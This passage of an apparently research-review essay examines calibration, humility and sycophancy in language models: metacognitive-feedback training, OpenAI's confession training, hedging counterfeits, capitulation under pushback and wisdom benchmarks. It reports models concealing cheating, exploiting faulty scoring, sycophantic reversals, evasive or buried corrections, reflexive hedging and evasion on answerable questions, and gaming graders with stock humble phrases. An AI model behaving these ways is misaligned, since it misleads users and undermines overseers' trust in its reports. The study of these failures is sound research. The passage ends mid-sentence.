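Training can also reward a model for accurately judging how well it has reported its own confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They aimed for faithful calibration, a match between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, which they estimated by consistency sampling.

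During training, the model writes several responses to a question and attaches a confidence to each sentence. The share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the internal one is the response's true faithfulness, F. The model then predicts this share, and the training method compares the prediction, F̂, with the truth:

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

Z is 1 when the model judges itself perfectly. Ordinary training strengthens a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the group average. For responses with above-average faithfulness, the new method multiplies the faithfulness part of that lead by 1 + Z. Suppose two responses each have a faithfulness lead of 0.2 and a true faithfulness of 0.8. If the model predicted 0.9 for the first, Z is 0.99 and the lead becomes about 0.40. If it predicted 0.2 for the second, Z is 0.64 and the lead becomes about 0.33. Training therefore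 favours the response whose faithfulness the model predicted more accurately. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so accurate self-judgement can't make up for misreporting the model's confidence.

After training on 2,000 trivia questions, the models' average faithfulness scores across ten sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Before training | Same rewards, no multiplier | With multiplier |
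|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help them. The multiplier made the largest difference for Qwen on tasks unlike the trivia it had trained on. But Llama's Brier score was worse with the multiplier (0.26) than without it (0.20).

Faithfulness is also limited by its definition, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is faithful when it says it is certain. The researchers included smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration, but the main target was the consistency signal that missed confident errors in Yax and colleagues' experiments.

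A model may also be able to raise Z without learning which of its responses are better. If its true faithfulness is usually around 0.8, it can score well by predicting 0.8 every time. Liu and colleagues report that self-judgement improved steadily during training, but they caution that predicting one's own performance is only one part of metacognition. A test like Kim and Moon's would show whether the model had learned more than its usual level of faithfulness.

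### Why training on one task may not be enough

If a model has a single internal signal of uncertainty, training it to use that signal in one way should help it in others. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested this with two tasks. The model either stated its confidence in an answer or chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

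To create the training examples, the researchers sampled each model's answer to each question several times. They used the level of agreement among the answers to decide which of two questions the model should pick. For single questions, they also looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that percentage. This step mattered because the models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08 with this step and 0.23 to 0.40 without it.

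Training on single questions partly carried over to new subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones. It also rose on questions about common misconceptions, but calibration on those questions got worse.

Training a model either to state its confidence or to choose between two questions did not reliably improve it at the other task. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models had learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1-mini's results on new subjects, and its AUROC on medical questions reached 0.79. With the same joint training, the larger Llama 3.1-70B also became better at stating its confidence, but it was worse at choosing between questions than when it had trained on that task alone.

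Those two tasks are very similar, so if practice at one does not transfer to the other, developers shouldn't assume that training in confidence will teach a model when to defer to an expert or how to balance two people's interests. Mixing many kinds of task seems more promising, although the Llama result is a reason to test each skill separately.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty about a wider range of failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its main answer, stating whether it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated on a task could admit it without losing reward.

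In tests, the model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed, such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions and trying to exploit faulty scoring. Training made its confessions modestly more honest.

Separating the two rewards removes one incentive to hide a mistake, but the confession comes after the answer, so someone still has to act on it. Confessions are also most useful for faults the model can detect, such as breaking a rule to finish a task, which its reasoning may record. A model won't confess to a false belief it firmly holds, because it doesn't recognize the belief as a mistake.

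### Metacognition as a practised skill

Human learners also need practice before good advice becomes a habit. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith argues that people acquire metacognitive skills much as they learn to drive. They first follow explicit instructions, slowly and with effort. With practice, the instructions turn into if–then rules that run automatically, such as "if my attention has drifted, return to the page". He calls this change proceduralization.

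The theory fits the move from prompting to training quite well. A prompt to look for missing facts resembles the beginner's instructions, and reward training might make that search a routine the model follows without a prompt. But Conway-Smith holds that a skill is flexible, unlike a rigid habit. He grades skills by how often they succeed, how many goals they can achieve and how well they adapt to new contexts.

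By that standard, current training produces rather narrow skills. It makes a model's confidence much more accurate on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar subjects, confidence depends more on how consistent the model's answers are than on how accurate they are. Practice at one way of reporting doubt may also not help with another. The theory suggests that a model that had fully absorbed a strategy might be less able to explain why it used it, since people often find automatic routines hard to describe. Conway-Smith's theory includes computational models and testable predictions, but we don't yet know whether language models learn in these stages.

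### Training without an answer key

The training experiments on confidence all use questions whose answers a program or another model can check. Willa's question about her quarrelling children has no value for o, which the Brier penalty requires, and no right option, which the loss used by Yax and colleagues requires.

Developers could have a panel of judges assess the advice and set o to 1 when they approve of it. The mathematics would still work, but p would now be the chance that the judges approve. The model would learn to give the advice they were most likely to approve of and to predict their approval honestly. That would be useful if the judges were wise and knew the family well. If they preferred confident or flattering advice, the model would learn to provide it, and its confidence would accurately predict their approval rather than whether the advice was good.

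Training a model to report how consistent its advice is doesn't require judges. For example, a model could learn to report that it recommends equal shares in seven runs out of ten. Willa would then at least know that the advice was not clear-cut, but not whether the seven runs or the other three reflected a better understanding of her family.

A more promising reward might build on the test that changes one fact in Willa's case. The model would gain a point for changing its advice when the fact matters and lose one for changing it when the fact is irrelevant. People would have to agree on which facts matter, but that is often easier than agreeing on what Willa should do. The reward would train context adaptability fairly directly, but it would help less with viewpoint balancing, because people may agree that both children's interests count and still disagree about how much weight each deserves.

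## Hedging, false modesty and evasion

If raters prefer a modest tone, a model can earn their approval just by sounding humble. Users may mistake several habits for intellectual humility. These habits fail in different ways, and a test that detects one can miss another.

### Four counterfeits

Suppose someone plans to open a café in a village of 900 people, expects 200 customers a day, and asks a model whether that is realistic. A humble model might reply, "Probably not, because you would need more than a fifth of the village every day. I don't know how much passing trade you'd get, and a busy road could change my answer, so it would be worth counting the traffic for a week before you sign the lease."

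That reply states the arithmetic firmly, identifies the most important missing fact, and fits its advice to that fact. Hedging, false modesty and evasion are imitations of intellectual humility that use much of the same language.

| Counterfeit | Sample answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive hedging: qualifying answers by habit | "It could perhaps be a little optimistic, although 900 people may arguably be a fairly small village, and results can vary." | The hedges fall on the obvious parts as well as the doubtful ones |
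| Performative humility: humble words that change nothing | "I'm only an AI and I'm often wrong. Plan for 200 customers, hire four staff and sign the five-year lease." | A model that felt certain would give the same advice |
| Epistemic cowardice: vagueness that avoids controversy or displeasure | "Every café is different. Some owners would call that ambitious and others achievable. Only you can decide." | The model can do the division but withholds the result |
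| Giving way under pushback | After first answering "Probably not" and hearing that the owner is sure: "You're right, I apologise. 200 a day is realistic." | The owner has supplied no new fact |

Many accounts of humility place it between arrogance and servility. All four answers sound servile, but the second is actually arrogant, because it risks someone's savings on an estimate already described as unreliable. A model that is far too confident in half its answers and far too cautious in the rest hasn't reached the middle either. Its average confidence may look sensible even though nearly every answer misleads.

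### What produces them

DeVilling argues that models learn to sound sure because the people who compare answers during training prefer fluent, complete replies and mark down "I don't know". Raters also like agreement. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Shapira and colleagues that training on a reward learned from people's preferences amplifies agreement whenever that reward favours agreeing over correcting.

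These preferences may also suppress doubt when users most need to hear it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious.

Developers' caution about liability and controversy probably explains some of the excessive hedging in models. If a user is harmed after following a model's advice, the developer would rather the reply had suggested consulting a professional. A vague answer on a divisive subject is also less likely to make the news. These motives are plausible, though it is hard to measure how much hedging they cause.

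When a grader checks only whether an answer is right, adding "I may be wrong" does not change the score. This kind of grading, which also encourages guessing, therefore does not reward a model for putting its caveats in the right places.

### Scoring hedges as warnings

A useful hedge appears when the model is likely to be wrong and is absent otherwise. Researchers can score hedges the way they would score a smoke alarm, with two figures:

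Precision = hedged wrong answers / all hedged answers

Recall = hedged wrong answers / all wrong answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 24.7% for models not asked to express doubt. The models also hedged 11.1% of their right answers.

Those figures imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. The models would have hedged roughly 11 of those 44, along with 6 of the 56 right ones. A user who checked only the 17 hedged answers would catch 11 mistakes and miss 33. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, little better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

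Precision is hard to interpret without the overall error rate. If the error rate is 44%, a model that hedged every answer would have 100% recall and 44% precision, the same precision as a model that hedged at random. Reflexive hedging therefore shows up as high recall with precision close to the error rate.

Perfect precision would be a bad target, though. A model that says it is 60% sure should be right six times in ten, and its hedges on those six answers are not false alarms. A better test is whether different words go with different error rates. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped one Qwen model's answers this way. The model was right 79.9% of the time when it used words like "confident", 41.7% with "likely" or "I believe", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". The order is right, but a reader would expect something "likely" to be true more than 42% of the time. The bigger problem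 is that 67% of the answers contained no such word, and only 58.7% of those were right.

Models are especially poor at flagging their assumptions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, some questions didn't specify who or what they were about. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, but only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

### Matching words to internal confidence

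A model can't hedge an error that it has no way of detecting, so it may be fairer to judge the model by its faithful calibration, which compares its words with its own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined a score for it:

Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The average is over the claims in a response. Decisiveness is how probable a reader would think a claim is, judging only by the model's wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. Another language model estimates both.

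Suppose a model says flatly that a bridge opened in 1932, but gives another year in 8 of 20 further answers. The flat answer has a decisiveness of 1 and the model's confidence is 0.6, so the answer scores 0.6. "I think it was 1932, but I'm not certain" might have a decisiveness of 0.6 and score 1. "This is a wild guess" might have a decisiveness of 0.2 and score 0.6, because the measure penalises false modesty as much as bluffing.

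Yona and colleagues compared models using a score that gives every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions because they never hedged. Asking them to convey uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores barely changed. The models often hedged answers they were confident in and stated uncertain ones firmly.

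*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. It also found that the 2024 study's method of scoring decisiveness had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of hedging phrases, compared with 0.67 for its own method. That casts doubt on the smaller differences in the earlier study but not on its main finding, because even a rough scale can detect that a model never hedges.

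Their remedy was a prompt that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedged language. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.75. With the examples alone, the model still scored about 0.69. Across the four models in that comparison, the examples alone produced between half and roughly three-quarters of the gain, so much of what the models lacked may have been practice with hedged language.

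*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use each hedging phrase at a consistent level of confidence, even if people would use it differently, such as "perhaps" for 90% sure. For each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it calculated the model's average internal confidence when using each phrase. The averages differed little between phrases. Within a set of questions, they typically varied by only about 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.

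Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly consistent order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A metacognitive prompt made the phrases harder to tell apart in all four models they tried it on. The kind of prompt that improved scores in *MetaFaith* may therefore make models sound better calibrated to people without giving each phrase a more distinct meaning.

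Developers can also train a model for faithfulness, either with metacognitive feedback or by fine-tuning it to match its hedges to its own uncertainty, as in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

### Is calibration without humility enough?

The title of DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* refers to a system that speaks courteously and with authority about things it cannot verify. DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. DeVilling thinks training on users' satisfaction builds the same indifference into a model, without any intention to deceive.

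On this view, good calibration does not make a speaker humbler, because humility concerns what the speaker asserts rather than probabilities. DeVilling's example is a trivia model that is perfectly calibrated but states every answer flatly.

The faithfulness studies support the first half of the argument. Models' internal confidence varied, but their unprompted wording did not reflect this. Liu and colleagues also tried Fact-and-Reflection, a method that aims to make confidence match accuracy by having a model state facts and reflect on them before answering. Faithfulness was between 0.17 and 0.29 with this method, compared with more than 0.5 when models were simply asked to express uncertainty. Making confidence more accurate therefore does not guarantee that a model's wording will reflect it.

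But DeVilling's own remedy is a form of faithful calibration. A humble model would assert things plainly above 90% confidence, add qualifiers between 60% and 80%, and put its doubts first below 60%. The trivia example shows that a probability the user never sees is not enough, but not that a model whose words matched the probability would still lack something.

The café example is a better test. Calibrated language would cure reflexive hedging, since a model that attaches "arguably" to an obvious fact is understating its confidence. It would also keep the model from giving way in some cases, because an owner's insistence is weak evidence and should barely change its confidence. But a model could still show performative humility by accurately saying it is only 30% sure of the estimate and then recommending the five-year lease anyway. It could also still show epistemic cowardice, because "every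 café is different" contains no claim whose confidence anyone could check. DeVilling's conclusion therefore holds for these two counterfeits, but mainly because humility also governs what a model advises and what it leaves out.

The causal explanation is less certain. DeVilling presents no new data, and the claim that raters punish doubt fits poorly with a result from *MetaFaith*. There, 83% of the time, human annotators preferred the more faithful responses to those produced by a simple request to express uncertainty. People may dislike badly placed hedges more than hedging itself. Later training also seems to improve faithfulness. With the best simple prompts, the version of Llama 3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 0.60, against 0.53 for the version without that training.

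### Corrections that users miss

A user study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yona and colleagues, suggests that expressing uncertainty in words reduces people's overreliance on a model when they are looking for information. This helps users when the model is wrong, but when it is right, hedging could weaken a correction they need.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how models correct people and whether people notice the corrections. The researchers gave seven models false statements in five languages. They either asked directly whether a statement was true or mentioned it in passing as part of another request, such as a student asking for search terms for an exam or a professor asking for papers on the subject.

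This comparison is a good way to detect evasion, because a model that calls a statement false when asked directly but doesn't tell the professor isn't ignorant of the error. The models pushed back in 65.3% of the information-seeking cases. Some came close to their rate under direct questioning, while others fell well short. They also pushed back less when the user attributed the claim to a textbook than to a friend. It is less clear why models withhold corrections, since one that has been asked for search terms may simply be doing the task rather than sparing the professor's feelings.

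The corrections were often hard to spot. Responses averaged 46.7 lines, of which two or three contained pushback. In 29.4% of all information-seeking responses, models mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the praise or confirmation first. Typically, fewer than half of the responses that pushed back said outright that the statement was wrong. Others used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

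The researchers then showed model responses to 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a response to each. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved the ratings in the right direction. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback alone, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%.

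Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly corrected beliefs. This difference could reflect different conventions of politeness, but the Chinese participants were also more educated on average. The responses were real model output, so they may have differed in more than tone, and students revising for an exam may not respond the same way as paid crowdworkers. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume that a polite correction has changed someone's mistaken belief.

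Making each response begin with "Wait a minute" led models to push back more often. In English, some pushed back as often as they did under direct questioning. However, some models also objected to more true statements.

### Giving way under pushback

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models abandon an answer when a user challenges it. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgements.

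Such averages hide large differences between types of question. Yang and colleagues tested eight current models, with reasoning switched off, in conversations where scripted users pushed a position for three turns. When a question had an answer, the position was always wrong. The models adopted it in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles. A model gave way 3.5% of the time on puzzles it could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on puzzles it couldn't solve.

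So most of these concessions came from models that had no sound answer to give up. A humble model would have said that it couldn't check the claim, though conceding does look a little like epistemic deference. Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted any wrong answers on the reasoning tasks.

The kind of pressure made little difference. Repeating the claim worked in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than emotional appeals (13.2%) or fallacious arguments (12.9%). Models endorsed users' personal choices far more often, in 77.0% of conversations. In 53 of the 303 conversations where a model offered crisis resources, it also endorsed the choice, so the resources look very much like a disclaimer with no effect on the advice.

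Unlike studies in which models keep their correct answers, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave up correct answers in 23% to 32% of trials and a GPT model in 17% to 19%, with large differences between languages.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how models' confidence changes as they reconsider an answer. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from a fictitious second model, along with its supposed accuracy. In some trials the answering model could see its own first answer, and in others the researchers hid it.

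Showing Gemma 3 12B its first answer made it less likely to change that answer. It did so in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the model received no advice, seeing its first answer left it overconfident by 21 percentage points.

It also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

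(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma moved about 2.6 times as far as this calculation recommends. In the example, that would take its confidence down to about 37%, and it would switch. It gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight. The prompt also said that the adviser had trained on the same data, which is a reason to give its opinion less weight, since the two might share mistakes.

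When the first answer was visible, as it is in an ordinary chat, the two errors partly cancelled. After opposing advice, Gemma was about 9 points overconfident, compared with 30 points underconfident when the answer was hidden. The model was still making both errors, arrogance and servility, but a developer who looked only at its final confidence might miss them. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. Because the advice came with a stated accuracy, the experiment does not directly test how models respond to an insistent user.

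Some changes of mind are improvements. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not they had answered correctly. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

With room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B initially answered 66.0% of general knowledge questions correctly. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its mistakes and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its mistakes, and its accuracy did not improve after the challenge.

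Pushback raises accuracy only when initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), which is 76% in the first case. A model with the same two rates but an initial accuracy of 90% would lose about 8 points. More accurate models therefore stand to lose more from routinely reconsidering their answers, unless they also get better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Lee also tried to remove the tendency to give way by altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. When answers were read before any reasoning, one setting made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. It cut abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

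Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Its concessions were mostly performative, so anyone who judged by the opening words would badly overestimate how often it changed its answer.

### Reticence on contested politics

Suppose a town is arguing about whether to charge drivers £8 a day to enter the centre, and a resident asks a model which side is right. Declining to choose may be principled. A model that talks to millions of people could nudge them all in the same direction, its leanings may be accidents of training, and people on both sides need to be able to rely on it. Declining also has drawbacks. The resident may want an opinion to argue with, silence can favour the status quo, and somebody has to decide which questions count as contested.

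Reticence becomes evasion when a model applies it to questions it can answer. If a nurse who drives in five days a week asks what the charge would cost her, the model should tell her £40 a week, not that opinions differ. When asked to judge the charge itself, a principled model would say openly that it won't pick a side, give the relevant facts and the best arguments, and do the same for a resident who took the opposite view. Companies that publish rules for their models' conduct, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec, face the problem of allowing models to withhold opinions on contested questions without encouraging them to avoid questions they can answer.

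A test of even-handedness compares how a model treats each side of a dispute, so it doesn't measure evasion. It might ask for the strongest case for the charge and the strongest case against it, then compare their length, quality and number of caveats. A model could pass by writing two equally empty paragraphs, and one that answered every factual question directly would still fail if it wrote a much better case for one side.

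Yang and colleagues measured whether models stay neutral under pressure. On contested policies, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's stance in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. The low figure does not show whether Grok's replies were informative or empty. A high figure would not prove political bias either, since a model that agreed with every user would treat both sides alike. Researchers could test for both problems by having users on each side push their own view, then asking the model a factual question, such as what a nurse would pay under the policy.

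## Testing for wise reasoning as a whole

A model could avoid habitual hedging, flattery and evasion and still give poor advice about a family quarrel. Psychologists have methods for scoring the overall quality of people's reasoning about such problems, and Johnson and colleagues want to adapt these methods for machines.

### How psychologists score people

The Berlin group's judges score what people say about a fictitious person's problem. Igor Grossmann's group uses a similar method for conflicts. Participants read about a dispute, then say what they think will happen, why, and what someone should do about it. Trained raters score the answers for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, expecting uncertainty and change, considering other people's perspectives, looking for a compromise, and caring whether the conflict ends.

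Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, used this method just after the Crimean referendum of March 2014, when they asked people about the conflict in Ukraine. Two raters gave each feature a score from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Cohen's kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.79 depending on the feature:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

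Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can be high when a feature is rare. If an expert finds humility in 10% of answers, a rater who never finds any will still agree with the expert 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so that rater's kappa is 0.

Trained raters are expensive, and each new scenario tends to need its own scoring guide. Questionnaires are cheaper, but people asked whether they are open-minded in general have every reason to say yes. Brienza and colleagues developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale as a compromise. Respondents recall one recent conflict and reconstruct where they were and what they thought and felt. They then rate 21 statements, such as "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective", from 1 to 5 for how much they did each thing at the time.

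In a project with 4,463 participants, the scale's internal consistency was about 0.90 (1 is the maximum), so people who scored high on some statements tended to score high on the rest. Unlike scores on general wisdom questionnaires, scores on this scale seemed largely unaffected by self-deception and the wish to look good. The humility statements may be the scale's weakest part. *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* reports consistency as low as about 0.67 for them and above 0.77 for the other groups of statements.

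The evidence that the scale measures a lasting trait is weaker. When 290 people described another conflict at least two years later, their two scores correlated at 0.48, so one score accounted for about 23% of the variation in the other. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports that the scale correlated with other measures of wisdom at only 0.19 to 0.39. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) warn that the choice of measure may strongly influence the results, because the measures rest on quite different definitions of wisdom.

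### What people say about themselves and what they do

Humility is especially hard to measure by asking people about it, because arrogant people may sincerely believe they are open to correction, while humble people remember times when they weren't. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) call this the "humility paradox" in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*.

They tried to avoid it by asking about particular acts. Participants recalled three recent differences of opinion: one of their own choosing, one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. For each, they said whether, and how much, they had done six things, such as listening carefully or trying to convince the other person. The researchers developed the questions in rural Honduras, where people found it hard to answer with numbers, and later interviewed 2,567 adults in 136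 villages. They also tested the method online in the United States.

In the English-speaking American sample, these reports had a correlation of only 0.28 with a popular questionnaire that asks people how intellectually humble they generally are. Across the samples, 74% to 81% of the variation was between situations for the same person, and the rest was between people. Whether someone had been wrong or right made a significant difference, as did the other person's status. People were still reporting on themselves, so the study only partly closes the gap between self-report and behaviour. A year-long study of 499 adults, reported in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, also found evidence against treating wisdom as a stable trait that shows up in the same way everywhere.

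If situations matter that much, a test needs a lot of them. Let s be the share of variation between people and n the number of situations. The reliability of a person's average score is then roughly

n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

With s at 0.2, a test with one situation has a reliability of 0.2, and a test with three has a reliability of 0.43. It takes 16 situations to reach 0.8, a common standard for a good test, and more if the scoring is noisy. The value of s may differ for language models, but a benchmark with a handful of dilemmas could easily rank models by which dilemmas happened to suit them.

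### Why questionnaires are worse for models

A developer could give a model the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, but a model with no memory of earlier conversations would have to invent the recent conflict it is supposed to recall. The developer could instead supply a conflict, as Brienza and colleagues did with Ukraine, and ask the model how it had reasoned about it. The result would still depend on the model's description of its own reasoning.

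In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. They gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-regulation, then measured the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. To test for sycophancy, for example, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion attached.

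Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

The largest Qwen model was an exception, matching the human direction 82% of the time, so the split may narrow in some larger models. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and its questionnaires did not cover wisdom. But it found that training a raw model into an assistant made its self-descriptions more stable and more like a coherent human personality. Steady, sensible answers to a wisdom questionnaire would therefore be poor evidence that a model behaves wisely.

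This is a problem for benchmarks that borrow human questionnaires. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models were highly rational overall, especially the larger ones. Some of its tests had models solve logic problems or play economic games. Others asked models to rate themselves, for example on how much they enjoy thinking, and those scores deserve much less weight.

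### The proposal for a machine test

Johnson and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks of metacognition concentrate on confidence, which is much easier to score. To test wisdom, they would write new, detailed versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use to test people. The model would reflect on what to do next, and raters would score both its reasoning and its choice against criteria fixed in advance. Other models could do the rating if their scores agreed closely enough with people's.

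The detail matters because a vague dilemma invites generic advice. If the dilemma is only that two colleagues disagree about a deadline, a model can do little except suggest that they talk. If the client has also moved the date twice, one colleague is covering for someone on sick leave, and the other promised the work without asking, the test can show whether the model takes these facts into account.

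Johnson and colleagues also want dilemmas about the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. For example, a manager might ask an AI agent to search staff messages to find out who complained to a journalist. An agent that reasons well would consider what it doesn't know, including whether the complaint was about safety and whether company policy allows the search. It would also consider the employee's interests and alternatives to searching or flatly refusing.

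The proposal includes no results. To find out how current models compare with human advisers, researchers could give both the same dilemmas and have raters score the replies without knowing who wrote them. Even with names removed, raters could recognize AI replies by their wording. In *A moral Turing test*, which used older OpenAI models, the word "appropriate" was a strong sign that a moral justification came from an AI, and participants picked up on it.

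### Models as graders

Automated grading has the most direct evidence of any part of the proposal. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) used language models to classify 347 Canadian and American adults' accounts of a conflict at work for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and a search for compromise. The best models agreed with expert human coders more than 80% of the time, with a median kappa of 0.80, which is about the level of agreement between the two human raters in the Ukraine study. GPT-4 with a few worked examples was among the best, but it was somewhat less accurate on humility.

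This shows that a model can recognise signs of wise reasoning in what people write, but not that it can reason wisely itself or grade other models. Someone describing a row with her boss has little reason to add humble phrases, whereas a model may have learned to add them. Before using an automated grader on models' answers, researchers would need to compare its scores with human ratings of those answers.

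Grades can also depend on the writer's role. *Chrysalis* (Arun, Vader and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for intellectual humility in messages from 36 computer science students, citing the earlier 80% agreement as support. On average, 24% of a student's messages showed humility when an AI tutor was teaching them, compared with 10% when they were teaching an AI. The researchers suggest that it is more acceptable for learners to be unsure. A developer might therefore raise a model's humility score by telling it to act as a student, without improving its judgement.

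### How to pass without being wise

The Berlin group published its problem about the 15-year-old who wants to marry, along with the scoring criteria, long before anyone trained a large language model, so a model may have seen both in training. Johnson and colleagues recommend keeping the structure of such problems and replacing the content. A much lower score on the new version would suggest that the model had memorised the original. However, a model that knows the scoring criteria could still tailor its answers to them, even when the dilemma is new.

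This reply would fit almost any quarrel: "I may not know the whole story, and things could change. Each of you probably sees this differently, so it's worth looking for a compromise." It expresses humility, acknowledges change and other perspectives, and suggests compromise, so a grader who checks only for these features would have to give it high marks. Including a few such replies among the real ones would be an easy way to test a human or machine grader.

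A model may also write a thoughtful passage that has no influence on the choice that follows it. A reasoning score based on that passage would measure only how well the model writes, which is a good reason to check whether its choice changes when the facts change.

Finally, sensible people may disagree about what the model should have chosen. The criteria count the search for compromise as wise, but someone whose colleague keeps taking credit for her work may have compromised too much already. Brienza and colleagues expected wise reasoners to balance cooperation against self-protection, and found that people with higher scores did. Customs also differ between cultures. Rudnev and colleagues asked only about disagreements between peers because social norms in the villages discouraged people from questioning a superior. A benchmark that rewarded frank challenges to a boss would treat one culture's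 norms as the standard for wisdom.

### Paired cases

A better test would use pairs of cases that differ in one fact, with only one case calling for humility. Suppose a shopkeeper writes, "My assistant Leo took £200 from the till last night. Should I sack him?" In one version, she mentions that three people used the till that evening. In the other, Leo was working alone and the shop's camera clearly shows him pocketing the notes.

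In the version with three people, the model should say that she doesn't yet know who took the money and suggest how to find out before she accuses anyone. In the version with the clear video, it should accept that Leo took the money and move on to what she should do about it. It might still be unsure why he did it, so the score should cover only its judgment about who took the money.

A model passes the pair only if it handles both versions correctly. If it expresses doubt about Leo's guilt in a share h of the doubtful cases and a share f of the clear ones, and the two are independent, it will pass about h × (1 − f) of the pairs:

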